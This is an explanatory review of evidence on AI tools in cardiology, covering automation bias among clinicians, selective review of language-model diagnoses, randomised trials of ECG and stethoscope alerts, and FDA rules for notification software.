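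That figure overstates disagreement. 222 of the patients had no usable report, mostly because their images failed the software's quality check. Among the other 632, the software and the cardiologist agreed 81% of the time. In some of the remaining 120 cases, the cardiologist may have reached no firm conclusion. Patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease most need a reliable answer, but agreement was less likely for them.

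Cardiologists diagnosed coronary disease in 153 patients, and the software alone flagged another 36. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that treating patients as positive if either the cardiologists or the software flagged them could identify more people at risk. This approach would also include any false alarms among the 36, and agreement data cannot show how many there were.

Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 British consultant cardiologists about how they would handle such conflicts with AI tools in general. The consultants described AI as advisory. If it contradicted them, they said they would keep to their own view and look for more evidence by ordering another test, reviewing the data or asking a colleague. They wanted to be 65% to 69% sure of their own diagnosis before disregarding the software. They mostly attributed disagreements to the fact that the software lacked information about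 the patient's history and other illnesses.

Participants who trusted AI more wanted to be more confident in their own judgment before overruling it. This is a sensible way to treat any second opinion, since people need a stronger reason to ignore a better adviser, though Mahdavi and colleagues call it paradoxical.

Cardiologists in the survey described what they believe they would do, but the reader experiments suggest that actual behaviour can differ. The consultants' strategy also requires physicians to have their own opinion and notice when the system disagrees with it, and a physician who sees the automated report first may never form one. Sánchez therefore favours having clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the system, though this proposal is untested.

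Even senior clinicians can miss errors in machine advice. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (2026), senior surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 difficult surgical cases. They then saw reference answers written by other surgeons and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable. Some revisions may reflect deference to the reference answers, but the imbalance suggests that the surgeons had at first accepted flawed answers more often than they had rejected good ones.

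### Accuracy cues

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy* lists Dratsch's proposed remedies for automation bias, which include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Showing a probability helps only if it is accurate, and the network tested in Boston gave scores for aortic stenosis that were far too high to serve as probabilities.

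Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a cue from outside the system giving the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomised 72 physicians trained to use language models. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The control group saw only the recommendations.

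The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, as a rough guide to how much to trust it in general. For each case, these physicians saw an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. Scores of 20%, 30% and 70%, for example, would have appeared as 40%.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be trivial or large.

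An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests how much accuracy there was to recover. According to the physician and newsletter writer Patel, physicians scored 84.9% when all six recommendations were sound and 73.3% when three contained errors. If the whole drop came from those three cases, wrong advice lowered scores on them by about 23 percentage points. All the physicians had training in AI, could choose whether to consult it and were free to reject its answers, but these safeguards did not prevent the drop.

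Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so their result does not show whether the general accuracy figure had any effect. They also used written cases in which half the recommendations contained errors. If errors were rarer, physicians might stop looking at the lights, or might accept a recommendation with a green light without thinking it through. None of these trials tested an equivalent for ECGs, which would be to run several independently trained networks on each trace and display how far they support the report.

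### SCOUT and review by uncertainty

A cue leaves the clinician to read every case. SCOUT, a system from Fuwai Hospital in Beijing, uses similar information to decide which cases a clinician reads at all. It checks the diagnoses of a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which sorts patients into types of coronary heart disease from their medical records. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the trial's registry entry, which names three signals of uncertainty:

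- Model heterogeneity is disagreement between different models given the same case.
- Stochastic inconsistency is variation in one model's answers when it handles the same case several times. Language models choose words partly at random, so an answer with weak support may change from run to run.
- Reasoning critique is an examination of the written reasoning behind the diagnosis, which may expose a faulty step even when the answer is stable.

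SCOUT combines the signals to decide whether a clinician should review the case. If uncertainty is low, it accepts the diagnosis without review. Otherwise, a clinician reviews the case together with the model's reasoning and the results of the checks.

The registry entry describes a randomised crossover trial with seven cardiologists, from junior residents to attending physicians. They were to review 54 cases in full, with the model's diagnosis in view, and 56 cases through SCOUT. The main outcome was review time per case, and the secondary outcomes included accuracy. The team presented the trial at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August. The presentation's title gives the headline result: ESC's *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs to preserve diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

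The time saving is nearly automatic, because cases that nobody opens take no time. The accuracy of the unopened diagnoses matters more, and 56 cases are too few to establish it. If SCOUT accepted half of them, 28 diagnoses went unreviewed. Even if all 28 were correct, the true error rate among accepted diagnoses could be as high as 10%. Adding more cardiologists would not narrow that range, because they would all skip the same 28 cases. A difference in difficulty between the 54 cases and the 56 could also hide a loss of accuracy or create the appearance of one.

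### Confident errors

Selective review misses errors that the system makes with confidence, because clinicians see only the less confident cases. *ConfTriage* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically for a method of judging lung nodules in which a language model passes its less confident cases to a specialist network. According to one of its theorems, the model's calibration error limits how much more risk this method carries than the best possible rule for choosing which cases to pass on. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Developers can reduce this gap by adjusting the confidence scores using a separate set of cases with known answers.

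Poor calibration can hide errors from clinicians who review only the cases about which a system is least certain. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and clinicians review the 500 least certain ones. If the system's stated confidence in the other 500 is 98% and 98% of them are correct, ten errors go unreviewed. If only 92% are correct, 40 errors do. The table shows how many errors remain when clinicians correct 60% of the errors they see (about the Swedish physicians' rate) or 80%.

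| Arrangement | Errors that clinicians see | Errors left at 60% corrected | Errors left at 80% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of all 1,000 cases | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Review of 500, accepted cases 98% right | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| Review of 500, accepted cases 92% right | 60 | 64 | 52 |

Selective review could be safer than reviewing every case if the AI's confidence is well calibrated. Clinicians with half as many cases, all marked as doubtful, might read them more carefully, and correcting 80% of the errors in those cases would leave fewer errors overall than correcting 60% across all cases. With poor calibration, even reviewers who caught every error in the marked cases would leave 40 errors in the cases they didn't review.

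Using three signals helps only if they fail on different cases. Models trained on similar material may all give the same wrong answer, and one model may repeat it on every run. Critiquing the reasoning won't reveal an error if the reasoning is sound but the record lacks a crucial fact. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) suggests that such failures are common. An expert clinician checked a language model's reviews of 277 British patients. The model recognised every patient who had a problem, but it got all the problems and remedies right for only 46.9% of patients. It failed mainly in applying knowledge to the patient's circumstances, and overconfidence was one of five recurring patterns of failure.

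ECG networks also make confident errors, such as the Korean network's high scores for patients with left bundle branch block. If a hospital sent clinicians only the scores near the threshold, it would treat many of these false alarms as certain, and clinicians would not review them.

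## Randomised trials in patients

An accurate ECG report helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, believes it and acts on it, and the treatment works. Tests on stored recordings measure the report's accuracy, and experiments on readers measure how clinicians interpret advice. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of all these steps. Researchers randomly choose which patients or clinicians get the software's output, then compare what happens to the two groups. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large enough difference at the end comes from the software and how people responded to it. The result doesn't show which step was responsible, which makes several of these trials hard to interpret.

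### Choosing whom to randomise and what to count

If researchers randomise patients, the same doctor receives alerts for some patients and not for others. The doctor may start looking harder for the disease in everyone, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The doctor may also give patients with alerts time or hospital beds that other patients would otherwise have had, which exaggerates the difference.

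Randomising doctors or whole practices avoids most of these problems. However, patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of patients by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of patients per doctor or practice and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are. With 189 patients per practice and a *ρ* of 0.01, the divisor is 2.9, so 22,641 patients would be worth about 7,900 independent ones.

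Most trials measure process outcomes, such as new diagnoses, scans, prescriptions or minutes until treatment. Patients care more about outcomes such as death, stroke and time in hospital, but these are much harder to study. Suppose alerts uncover five extra cases of low ejection fraction per 1,000 patients, and treating 20 such cases prevents one death. Alerts would prevent 0.25 deaths per 1,000 patients. If 30 in every 1,000 patients die without alerts, a trial would need about seven million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If a trial finds more diagnoses but no fewer deaths, the extra diagnoses may not have helped, or the trial may have been too small to detect the benefit.

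### Alerts for low ejection fraction

The first large trial of this kind was *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (EAGLE, 2021). It randomised 120 American primary care teams, with 358 clinicians, and included 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG in routine care. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that when the network flagged an ECG, the clinician received an email suggesting an ultrasound. Further emails followed if the clinician neither ordered one nor gave a reason.

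In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a different network on 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital, none of whom were under a cardiologist's care. Patients' medical record numbers determined whether their doctors saw an on-screen alert. Both trials counted new diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 50% or less, within 90 days in EAGLE and within 30 days in the Taiwanese trial.

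| | EAGLE, alerts | EAGLE, no alerts | Hospital, alerts | Hospital, no alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| New diagnoses, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Had an ultrasound, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Had an ultrasound, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |

In both trials, alerts led to about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients whose ECGs the software read. In EAGLE, the extra diagnoses came from extra ultrasounds of flagged patients. If every new diagnosis followed an ultrasound, about 39% of flagged patients' ultrasounds found low ejection fraction with alerts and 38% without. The extra ultrasounds therefore found it about as often as those doctors would have ordered anyway. Many undiagnosed cases probably remained among the half of flagged patients who never had an ultrasound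 despite the emails.

The hospital result is harder to explain, because doctors with alerts scanned a smaller share of flagged patients and still found more disease. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts made doctors more selective, often after consulting a cardiologist. Consultations among flagged patients did rise with alerts, from 23.5% to 29.3%. But even among flagged patients who had no consultation, scans found low ejection fraction more often with alerts (32%) than without (18%). Every flagged patient in the alert group had the same high-risk alert, so doctors could not use it to choose which of them to scan. Chance may account for part of the difference.

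Tsai and colleagues also changed their main outcome. Their original registry entry specified an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days, among 84,000 patients at several hospitals. They updated the entry in October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended, and explain that a higher ejection fraction limit suited inpatients better. The change matters because the alerts increased diagnoses only among milder cases. Doctors diagnosed an ejection fraction of 30% or less in 18 patients in each group, and one of 31% to 50% in 86 patients with alerts and 53 without. Deaths within 30 days were almost equal, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

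In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials and judged EAGLE to be at high risk of bias. A common concern across the trials was that staff knew which group they were in. This matters when the outcome is a diagnosis, because a clinician who expects low ejection fraction may record a borderline scan differently.

Ong and colleagues also include a Nigerian trial of AI screening for pregnancy-related weak heart pumping in 1,195 women. An AI stethoscope roughly doubled the odds of finding the condition (odds ratio 2.12, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 4.27). The odds ratio for a neural network reading 12-lead ECGs was 1.75, but its confidence interval (0.85 to 3.62) was compatible with no effect.

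### Alerts for atrial fibrillation

Clinicians can check an alert for atrial fibrillation against the ECG trace, and an effective treatment exists for many patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) tested such alerts at two Taiwanese hospitals by randomising 233 doctors who were not cardiologists. Among their 17,817 patients, the software found atrial fibrillation in 520 who were at risk of stroke, had no earlier diagnosis and were not taking anticoagulants.

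Among these patients, 23.3% of those whose doctors received alerts had a prescription for a newer anticoagulant within 90 days of leaving hospital, compared with 12.0% of those whose doctors did not. This amounts to one extra prescription for every nine patients flagged. The pooled counts in Ong and colleagues' review imply that diagnoses were also more common with alerts, at about 48% of flagged patients compared with 36% without.

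About half the flagged patients had no recorded diagnosis even when their doctor had an alert. The published rates do not show how often doctors looked at the trace and correctly rejected the alert, or how often they ignored a correct one.

The trial also had four main outcomes, which gave it four chances of a positive result. Two improved, while the other two, ultrasound scans and visits to cardiologists, did not rise significantly. Judging by the published confidence intervals, neither improvement would remain statistically significant after the simplest correction for testing four outcomes.

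There was no significant difference in strokes or deaths, but the trial was very unlikely to detect one because the alerts led to only about 31 extra patients receiving an anticoagulant. If 3% of them would otherwise have had a stroke during the trial, and the drugs prevent two-thirds of strokes, the alerts would have prevented less than one stroke.

### The Taiwanese mortality trial

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, found fewer deaths in the group assigned to AI alerts. Their network predicts a patient's risk of dying from any cause. They randomised 15,965 emergency and hospital patients of 39 doctors. If a patient in the alert group scored above the 95th percentile of an earlier reference population, the doctor received a warning. About 10% of trial patients scored that high, rather than 5%, because the trial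 population was sicker than the reference population.

Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference of 0.7 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). A few more deaths in the alert group would have pushed the upper limit past 1, the value for no effect.

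The benefit was concentrated in high-risk patients, the group in which the alerts could have had an effect. In the newsletter post *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Topol puts the reduction at about seven deaths per 100 high-risk patients. These patients were a tenth of the total, so that is about 0.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients overall, which matches the difference across the whole trial. This pattern makes a chance result less likely, though it doesn't show what the doctors did to prevent the deaths.

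Merschel (2023) reports in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* that the alerts arrived by text message within minutes. The researchers asked doctors to take the alerts seriously but let them decide how to respond. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care. Close monitoring could save someone with a dangerous rhythm or an untreated infection, and a second look could reveal a missed heart attack, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

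Better treatment of heart disease can explain only part of the result. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% in the alert group died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% in the group without alerts. This difference accounts for about two of the seven deaths avoided per 100 patients. The estimate is uncertain because 0.2% of roughly 800 patients is one or two people. Most of the other avoided deaths must have had non-cardiac causes. In the group without alerts, a high score also predicted deaths from sepsis and cancer, so the network seems to detect severe illness in general.

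Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, told Merschel that the extra time and testing might matter more than the AI's predictions. A trial could test this by adding a third group, whose doctors would receive the same number of alerts, chosen by an ordinary early warning score based on measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. If deaths fell just as much in that group, hospitals could get the benefit without the AI.

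The same doctors treated both groups, so they may also have moved attention or intensive care beds from patients without alerts to patients with alerts. Part of the difference between the groups would then come from worse care in the comparison group. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this problem.

No one appears to have repeated the result. Ong and colleagues, who last searched in April 2026, found no other trial with death from any cause as its main outcome. The Taiwanese trials of alerts for low ejection fraction and atrial fibrillation found no significant difference in deaths, but they tested different alerts and were not designed to detect such a difference. Largely the same research group ran them, so even a matching result would not have been independent confirmation. The group's medical centre has licensed the mortality network to the computer maker Quanta, and several of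 the researchers may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Merschel reports that 14 of the military hospitals already use it.

### Faster treatment of heart attacks

For a blocked coronary artery, the usual process outcome is door-to-balloon time, which runs from the patient's arrival until a doctor opens the artery with a balloon. Ong and colleagues report that ARISE, another trial by the Taiwanese group, reduced this time by 14 minutes. The trial included 43,234 patients, but only those with a STEMI could benefit, so the 14-minute figure is based on far fewer people.

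A study in a Korean emergency department found a smaller gain. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026), doctors saw the software's output on alternate days over a year. Door-to-balloon time averaged 40 minutes on days with AI and 47 on days without. Death rates among admitted patients were almost the same, at 17.0% and 16.8%. The days were not assigned at random, so other differences between them could have affected the times.

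The DIFOCCULT-3 trial should provide stronger evidence. According to *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction*, it randomises 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish hospitals to test whether Queen of Hearts, the network for detecting blocked arteries, improves their outcomes. The main outcome combines deaths and returns to hospital within a year.

The published paper describes the trial's design, and no journal appears to have published the main result as of early December 2026. Recruitment began in October 2024 and was due to end a year later, so the last patients would have completed follow-up only recently.

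The results released so far come from a conference presentation and from Powerful Medical, which makes the software. In October 2025, the company announced that patients in the AI group had received treatment "up to five hours faster" and had better short-term outcomes. The announcement does not include the average time saved, event counts or confidence intervals. Even if some patients were treated five hours sooner, most may have benefited little. The company described the announced results as secondary and expected survival data in 2026. On another page, it states that the trial "confirms" the clinical impact of its software, which is premature without the main result.

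DIFOCCULT-3 is open-label, so doctors know which patients are in the AI group. This could influence whether a doctor readmits someone with mild symptoms, but not whether a patient is recorded as dead. The results will therefore be more convincing if deaths fall as well as the combined total.

HEART-AI, at the Montreal Heart Institute, is also unfinished. Syfrah reproduces a July 2025 registry entry that lists 16,160 planned participants and a planned completion date of January 2027. The platform shows clinicians the EchoNext network's score for structural heart disease for some patients and hides it for others. The main outcome is the time from the first ECG to a diagnosis by ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. This will show whether the score helps patients with structural disease get a scan sooner, but not whether an earlier diagnosis improves their health.

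### PROTEUS and the limits of a small difference

PROTEUS, the trial of software for stress echocardiograms, tested whether cardiologists who used the software would refer the right patients for angiography. *Artificial intelligence-augmented decision-making failed to show non-inferiority* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises the results for the 2,213 patients who completed the trial. A referral counted as correct if the patient had severe coronary disease that needed treatment. A decision not to refer counted as wrong if the patient had an acute coronary event within six months.

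The researchers scored the decisions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Cardiologists with the software scored 0.63 and those without it scored 0.55. The trial nevertheless failed to show non-inferiority, which the researchers had defined in advance as the software lowering the score by no more than 0.05. The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference had to lie above −0.05, but it ran from −0.22 to 0.39.

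The interval is so wide that the software could have made decisions much better, much worse or no different. It is this wide because few patients needed a referral. The difference in sensitivity had an interval from −22 to 40 percentage points, which suggests that each group contained only about 20 such patients. More than 2,000 patients were not enough because nearly all of them were correctly left unreferred in both groups.

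The AI group included patients without a usable software report, which may also have diluted the effect because the software could not have influenced their care. They made up about a quarter of the patients in Mahdavi and colleagues' analysis.

Xi and Shroff describe a significant benefit at hospitals that perform few stress echocardiograms, but the interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.62, includes zero. The result justifies another trial in such hospitals but is not yet evidence that the software helps them.

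### TRICORDER and two ways of analysing a trial

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving general practices AI stethoscopes to use as they liked. The trial randomised 205 British practices. Staff at 96 practices, with 701,933 registered patients, received the stethoscopes and training, while the other 109, with 851,242 patients, continued as usual. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and single-lead ECG, and three algorithms check for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

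After 12 months, practices with the stethoscope had not diagnosed more heart failure than those without it (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The groups also did not differ in how many patients were diagnosed in the community rather than in hospital, where heart failure is often found only in an emergency.

In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Imperial College London's account of the trial, Medcalf reports 1,342 new cases with the stethoscope and 1,984 without. The group without the stethoscope had 21% more patients, so the raw numbers overstate the difference. The rates were 1.9 cases per 1,000 registered patients with the stethoscope and 2.3 without. The published ratio of 0.94 is closer to 1 than the ratio of these rates, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences between the practices.

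Clinicians made little use of the stethoscopes. The 972 who tried them recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each in a year, and use declined over time. Kelshiker told Medcalf that the device added steps to appointments and was poorly integrated with electronic health records.

The comparison of all 205 practices is an intention-to-treat analysis. It counts every patient in the group their practice was randomly assigned to, whether or not anyone used the stethoscope on them. This preserves the benefit of randomisation and measures the effect of supplying the device.

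A per-protocol analysis includes only people who received the intervention as planned. Kelshiker and colleagues compared patients examined with the stethoscope with similar patients from the other practices, and found much higher rates of diagnosis:

| Condition | Ratio of diagnosis rates, per-protocol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
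| Valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why this comparison is weak in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The trial randomised which practices had stethoscopes, but not which patients the doctors examined with them. Patients in the comparison group had seen a clinician in person at least once, but not necessarily for a heart examination. The researchers could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records.

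TRICORDER's published protocol let clinicians use the device at their own discretion, and they would naturally use it on patients who were breathless or had a murmur. Suppose 1,000 patients visit a practice, of whom 100 are breathless. Doctors diagnose heart failure in 10% of the breathless patients and 1% of the others, so 19 people receive a diagnosis. If the doctors used a stethoscope that does nothing on 50 of the breathless patients, five of those 50 (10%) would receive a diagnosis, compared with 1.9% of all patients at an identical practice without the device, so the stethoscope would appear to increase the diagnosis rate about fivefold.

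Kelshiker and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing comparison patients with similar recorded characteristics. But they could match only on what the records contained, and doctors often don't record what they suspect during an appointment. The true effect on the people examined could lie anywhere between no effect and the published ratios.

Low use of the device could by itself have hidden a real benefit. The examinations covered at most 1.8% of the registered patients. If those patients had an average risk of heart failure, a device that multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33 would have raised the total by only 2.4%, close to the confidence interval's upper limit of a 2% increase. If the doctors had examined patients at five times the average risk, the total would have risen by 12%, which is well outside the interval. The trial therefore gives some evidence against the largest claims for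 the device, but it cannot show that the device has no benefit.

Lumley notes that the BBC and the *Guardian* reported the per-protocol results from a conference in August 2025, before the main analysis was available to readers. After publication, the manufacturer's announcement, *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (Eko Health, 2026), led with the increase in detection among examined patients.

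PULsE-AI, an earlier English trial, showed the same pattern. It used an algorithm to select people for atrial fibrillation testing from their health records. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of high-risk people offered testing and 4.93% of those not offered it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among those who took the tests, the figure was 9.41%. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline, so only the comparison of 5.63% with 4.93% is randomised.

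### The 2026 meta-analysis

Ong and colleagues' 31 trials included 1,685,717 patients, of whom 92% were in TRICORDER. AI improved the main outcome in 22 trials and had no significant effect on it in nine. Most of the improvements were in process outcomes. Only three trials used what Ong and colleagues call a hard clinical outcome as their main outcome. Of these, only the mortality trial tested alerts from ECGs.

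They combined results where several trials had measured the same outcome. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with AI.

| Outcome | Trials | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure detected, AI reading ECGs | 4 | 1.22 | 0.70 to 2.14 | Low |
| Atrial fibrillation diagnosed | 2 | 1.27 | 0.49 to 3.28 | Very low |
| Ultrasound performed, AI reading ECGs | 2 | 1.03 | 0.69 to 1.53 | Very low |
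| Major cardiovascular events, AI reading images | 3 | 0.74 | 0.58 to 0.96 | Low |

The heart failure estimate combines four trials with conflicting results. EAGLE, the Taiwanese hospital trial and the Nigerian trial found more cases with AI, but TRICORDER did not. Without TRICORDER, the ratio rises to 1.36, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.85. The review's summary table gives this higher figure as the result for all four trials, which makes the evidence look more favourable than it does in the main analysis.

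Averaging the results of these trials is of limited use because they tested different things. In EAGLE, the software read every ECG automatically and emailed the clinician. In TRICORDER, a clinician had to use a new device during an appointment. The contrast suggests that how a tool is delivered matters at least as much as its accuracy, although the trials also differed in their patients, software and health systems.

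The reduction in major cardiovascular events is the most encouraging result in the table, but it comes from three trials that used AI to analyse scans rather than ECGs. Two used scans of the coronary arteries and one used brain scans taken after a stroke. Removing any one of these trials makes the reduction statistically insignificant.

Ong and colleagues judged only seven of the 31 trials to be at low risk of bias. The median follow-up was six months, which is short for a disease like heart failure, where treatment may take years to show its full benefit. None of the trials examined whether the software became less accurate over time. Two of the reviewers have founded companies that sell AI for ECGs or heart imaging, but the review's conclusions are not very favourable to such products.

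### From assisted to autonomous use

In nearly all these trials, a clinician made the decisions, using the software's output as advice. The findings therefore apply to the software and clinician together, and removing the clinician would change what happens after both positive and negative outputs.

Clinicians often did not prescribe treatment after a positive result. In the atrial fibrillation trial, about 64 of the 275 flagged patients whose doctors received alerts were later prescribed a newer anticoagulant. Software that started treatment automatically would have treated all 275, including anyone whose ECG it had misread and anyone whose bleeding risk was too high. The trial cannot show whether treatment would have helped or harmed the other 211 or so.

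The alerts were also added to ordinary care, so doctors could still order a scan for a patient the software did not flag. In EAGLE's comparison group, more than 40% of new diagnoses of low ejection fraction were in people the network had not flagged. Autonomous software that cleared those patients could have delayed or prevented their diagnosis.

Tsai and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of what would happen if doctors cancelled the ultrasound for every patient the network classed as low risk. In the group without alerts, doctors scanned 1,140 patients and found 71 with low ejection fraction. The network had classed 892 of the 1,140 as low risk. Cancelling their scans would have avoided 78% of the ultrasounds but missed 21 of the 71 cases (30%). Only one of the 21 had an ejection fraction of 30% or less, so a hospital short of ultrasound staff might consider this approach. However,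 doctors also order these scans for other reasons, such as suspected valve disease, and the data do not show what else the hospital would have missed.

One ultrasound trial in Ong and colleagues' review came closer to replacing a person with AI. It randomised scans from 3,035 patients to an initial assessment by AI or by a sonographer, the specialist who performs the scan. Later assessments changed the AI's measurements of ejection fraction less often than the sonographers', by 10.4 percentage points. This supports letting AI make the first measurement when a person checks it afterwards.

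To test autonomous clearance, researchers would have to let the software's negative result stand in one group, have clinicians review similar cases in the other, and follow everyone for missed disease. If 1% of patients came to serious harm under ordinary care, researchers would need about 25,000 patients in each group to show that the software raised this to no more than 1.25%.

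## What regulators ask for before and after release

Companies can usually sell ECG software without first running a randomised trial. In the United States, the evidence they need depends on how risky the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers that type of device and whether a similar one is already on sale. The agency also reviews the software's stated purpose, which largely determines what role the clinician keeps.

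### Three routes to the US market

American law sorts medical devices into three classes (FDA, 2025). Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and truthful labelling. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the agency writes for each type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval because they are important to life or health, or potentially dangerous, and the agency knows too little to rely on general and special controls alone. A new type of device is automatically in class III until the agency acts (FDA, 2024).

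| Route | When it applies | Usual clinical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device that does not need premarket approval is already on sale | A comparison with that device, often without clinical data, though diagnostic AI usually needs an accuracy test |
| De Novo classification | The device is new but carries low or moderate risk | A clinical test, which for ECG software can use stored recordings |
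| Premarket approval | The device is in class III, like a public defibrillator | The device's own evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually including a clinical trial |

A De Novo decision also creates a category, and later products can obtain clearance by comparison with the first one in it.

Software that reads heart rhythms seldom needs a new regulatory category. *Cardiology AI*, by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, lists 48 cleared devices that apply machine learning to ECGs, half of all the cardiology AI devices it includes. Those that speed up or replace an over-read typically enter the market under decades-old codes for ECG programs.

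Whether two devices are similar enough is a matter of judgement. *Heartbeam wins appeal, gains FDA clearance* (Boyle, 2025) describes software that synthesizes a 12-lead ECG for assessing arrhythmias. The FDA ruled in November 2025 that the software was not equivalent to an existing device, then cleared it on appeal by 10 December.

### The special controls for notification software

Networks that detect disease no reader can see on the trace had no older program to be compared with. In 2023, Viz.ai obtained a De Novo classification for Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* names the new category "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software" and numbers it 21 CFR 870.2380. The final order took effect on 11 September 2026, although the classification had applied since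 August 2023 (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*).

Software in this category uses measurements from routine care to suggest how likely a patient is to have one particular condition. The FDA's 2023 decision describes the result as a basis for further testing and "not intended to provide diagnostic quality output". The decision also excludes software for detecting arrhythmias. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists later additions to the category, including software for low ejection fraction, pulmonary hypertension and the risk of atrial fibrillation. The atrial fibrillation software presumably qualifies because it predicts an arrhythmia rather than identifying one on the trace.

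The 2023 decision sets four special controls. The longest concerns clinical testing:

- The test must use real-world data from representative patients, independent of the training data.
- It must include at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data.
- It must contain enough cases from important groups, such as ethnic groups and users of different ECG machines, to estimate accuracy in each.
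- The maker must explain how it established the true diagnoses and show that the output is consistent over the full range of inputs.
- The maker must justify its accuracy targets by the risks of follow-up testing, and report results for each site, demographic group and recording system.

Viz HCM's test shows how much these requirements allow. It used 3,196 stored ECGs from three hospitals in and around Boston. Sensitivity was 68.4% overall but ranged from 57.5% to 73.9% across the hospitals. Only 15 Asian patients had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in that group ran from 48% to 90%. One cardiologist decided each diagnosis, and a second checked only 60 cases. Patients counted as free of the disease if their charts did not mention it and any available scans showed no sign of it, so if the software missed an undiagnosed case, the test would have recorded a correct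 answer.

Under another control, the maker must describe the software's model, its inputs and outputs, and the patients it supports, and must test the software in the system where it will run. The maker must also explain how recording equipment affects the results, how the software checks signal quality, and what protects the output from user errors and faulty components.

The third control requires the maker to assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output. Viz.ai observed 16 clinicians in two scenarios. All of them understood the purpose of the alert and that they should not use it to make a diagnosis, and 15 acknowledged the alert and reviewed the ECG. This shows that they understood the instructions, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave after months of use. The FDA names overreliance as one of four risks of this software, but the only safeguards it lists against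 that risk are this assessment and the labelling.

The last control covers labelling. The label must summarise the test methods, results, patients and equipment, state the minimum performance to expect, and name any groups in which the software may do worse. It must also explain how to interpret the output and what follow-up is typical. Finally, it must warn users not to rule out follow-up just because the software found nothing, and state that the output does not replace a full evaluation and may not be enough on its own to justify further tests.

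The warning about negative results matters because Viz HCM missed 92 of the 291 patients with the disease, and patients it misses depend on clinicians heeding that warning. The FDA called such misses the primary risk and reasoned that the software's specificity, at 99.1%, was high enough to address it. But specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly identifies as negative, so it has no bearing on misses.

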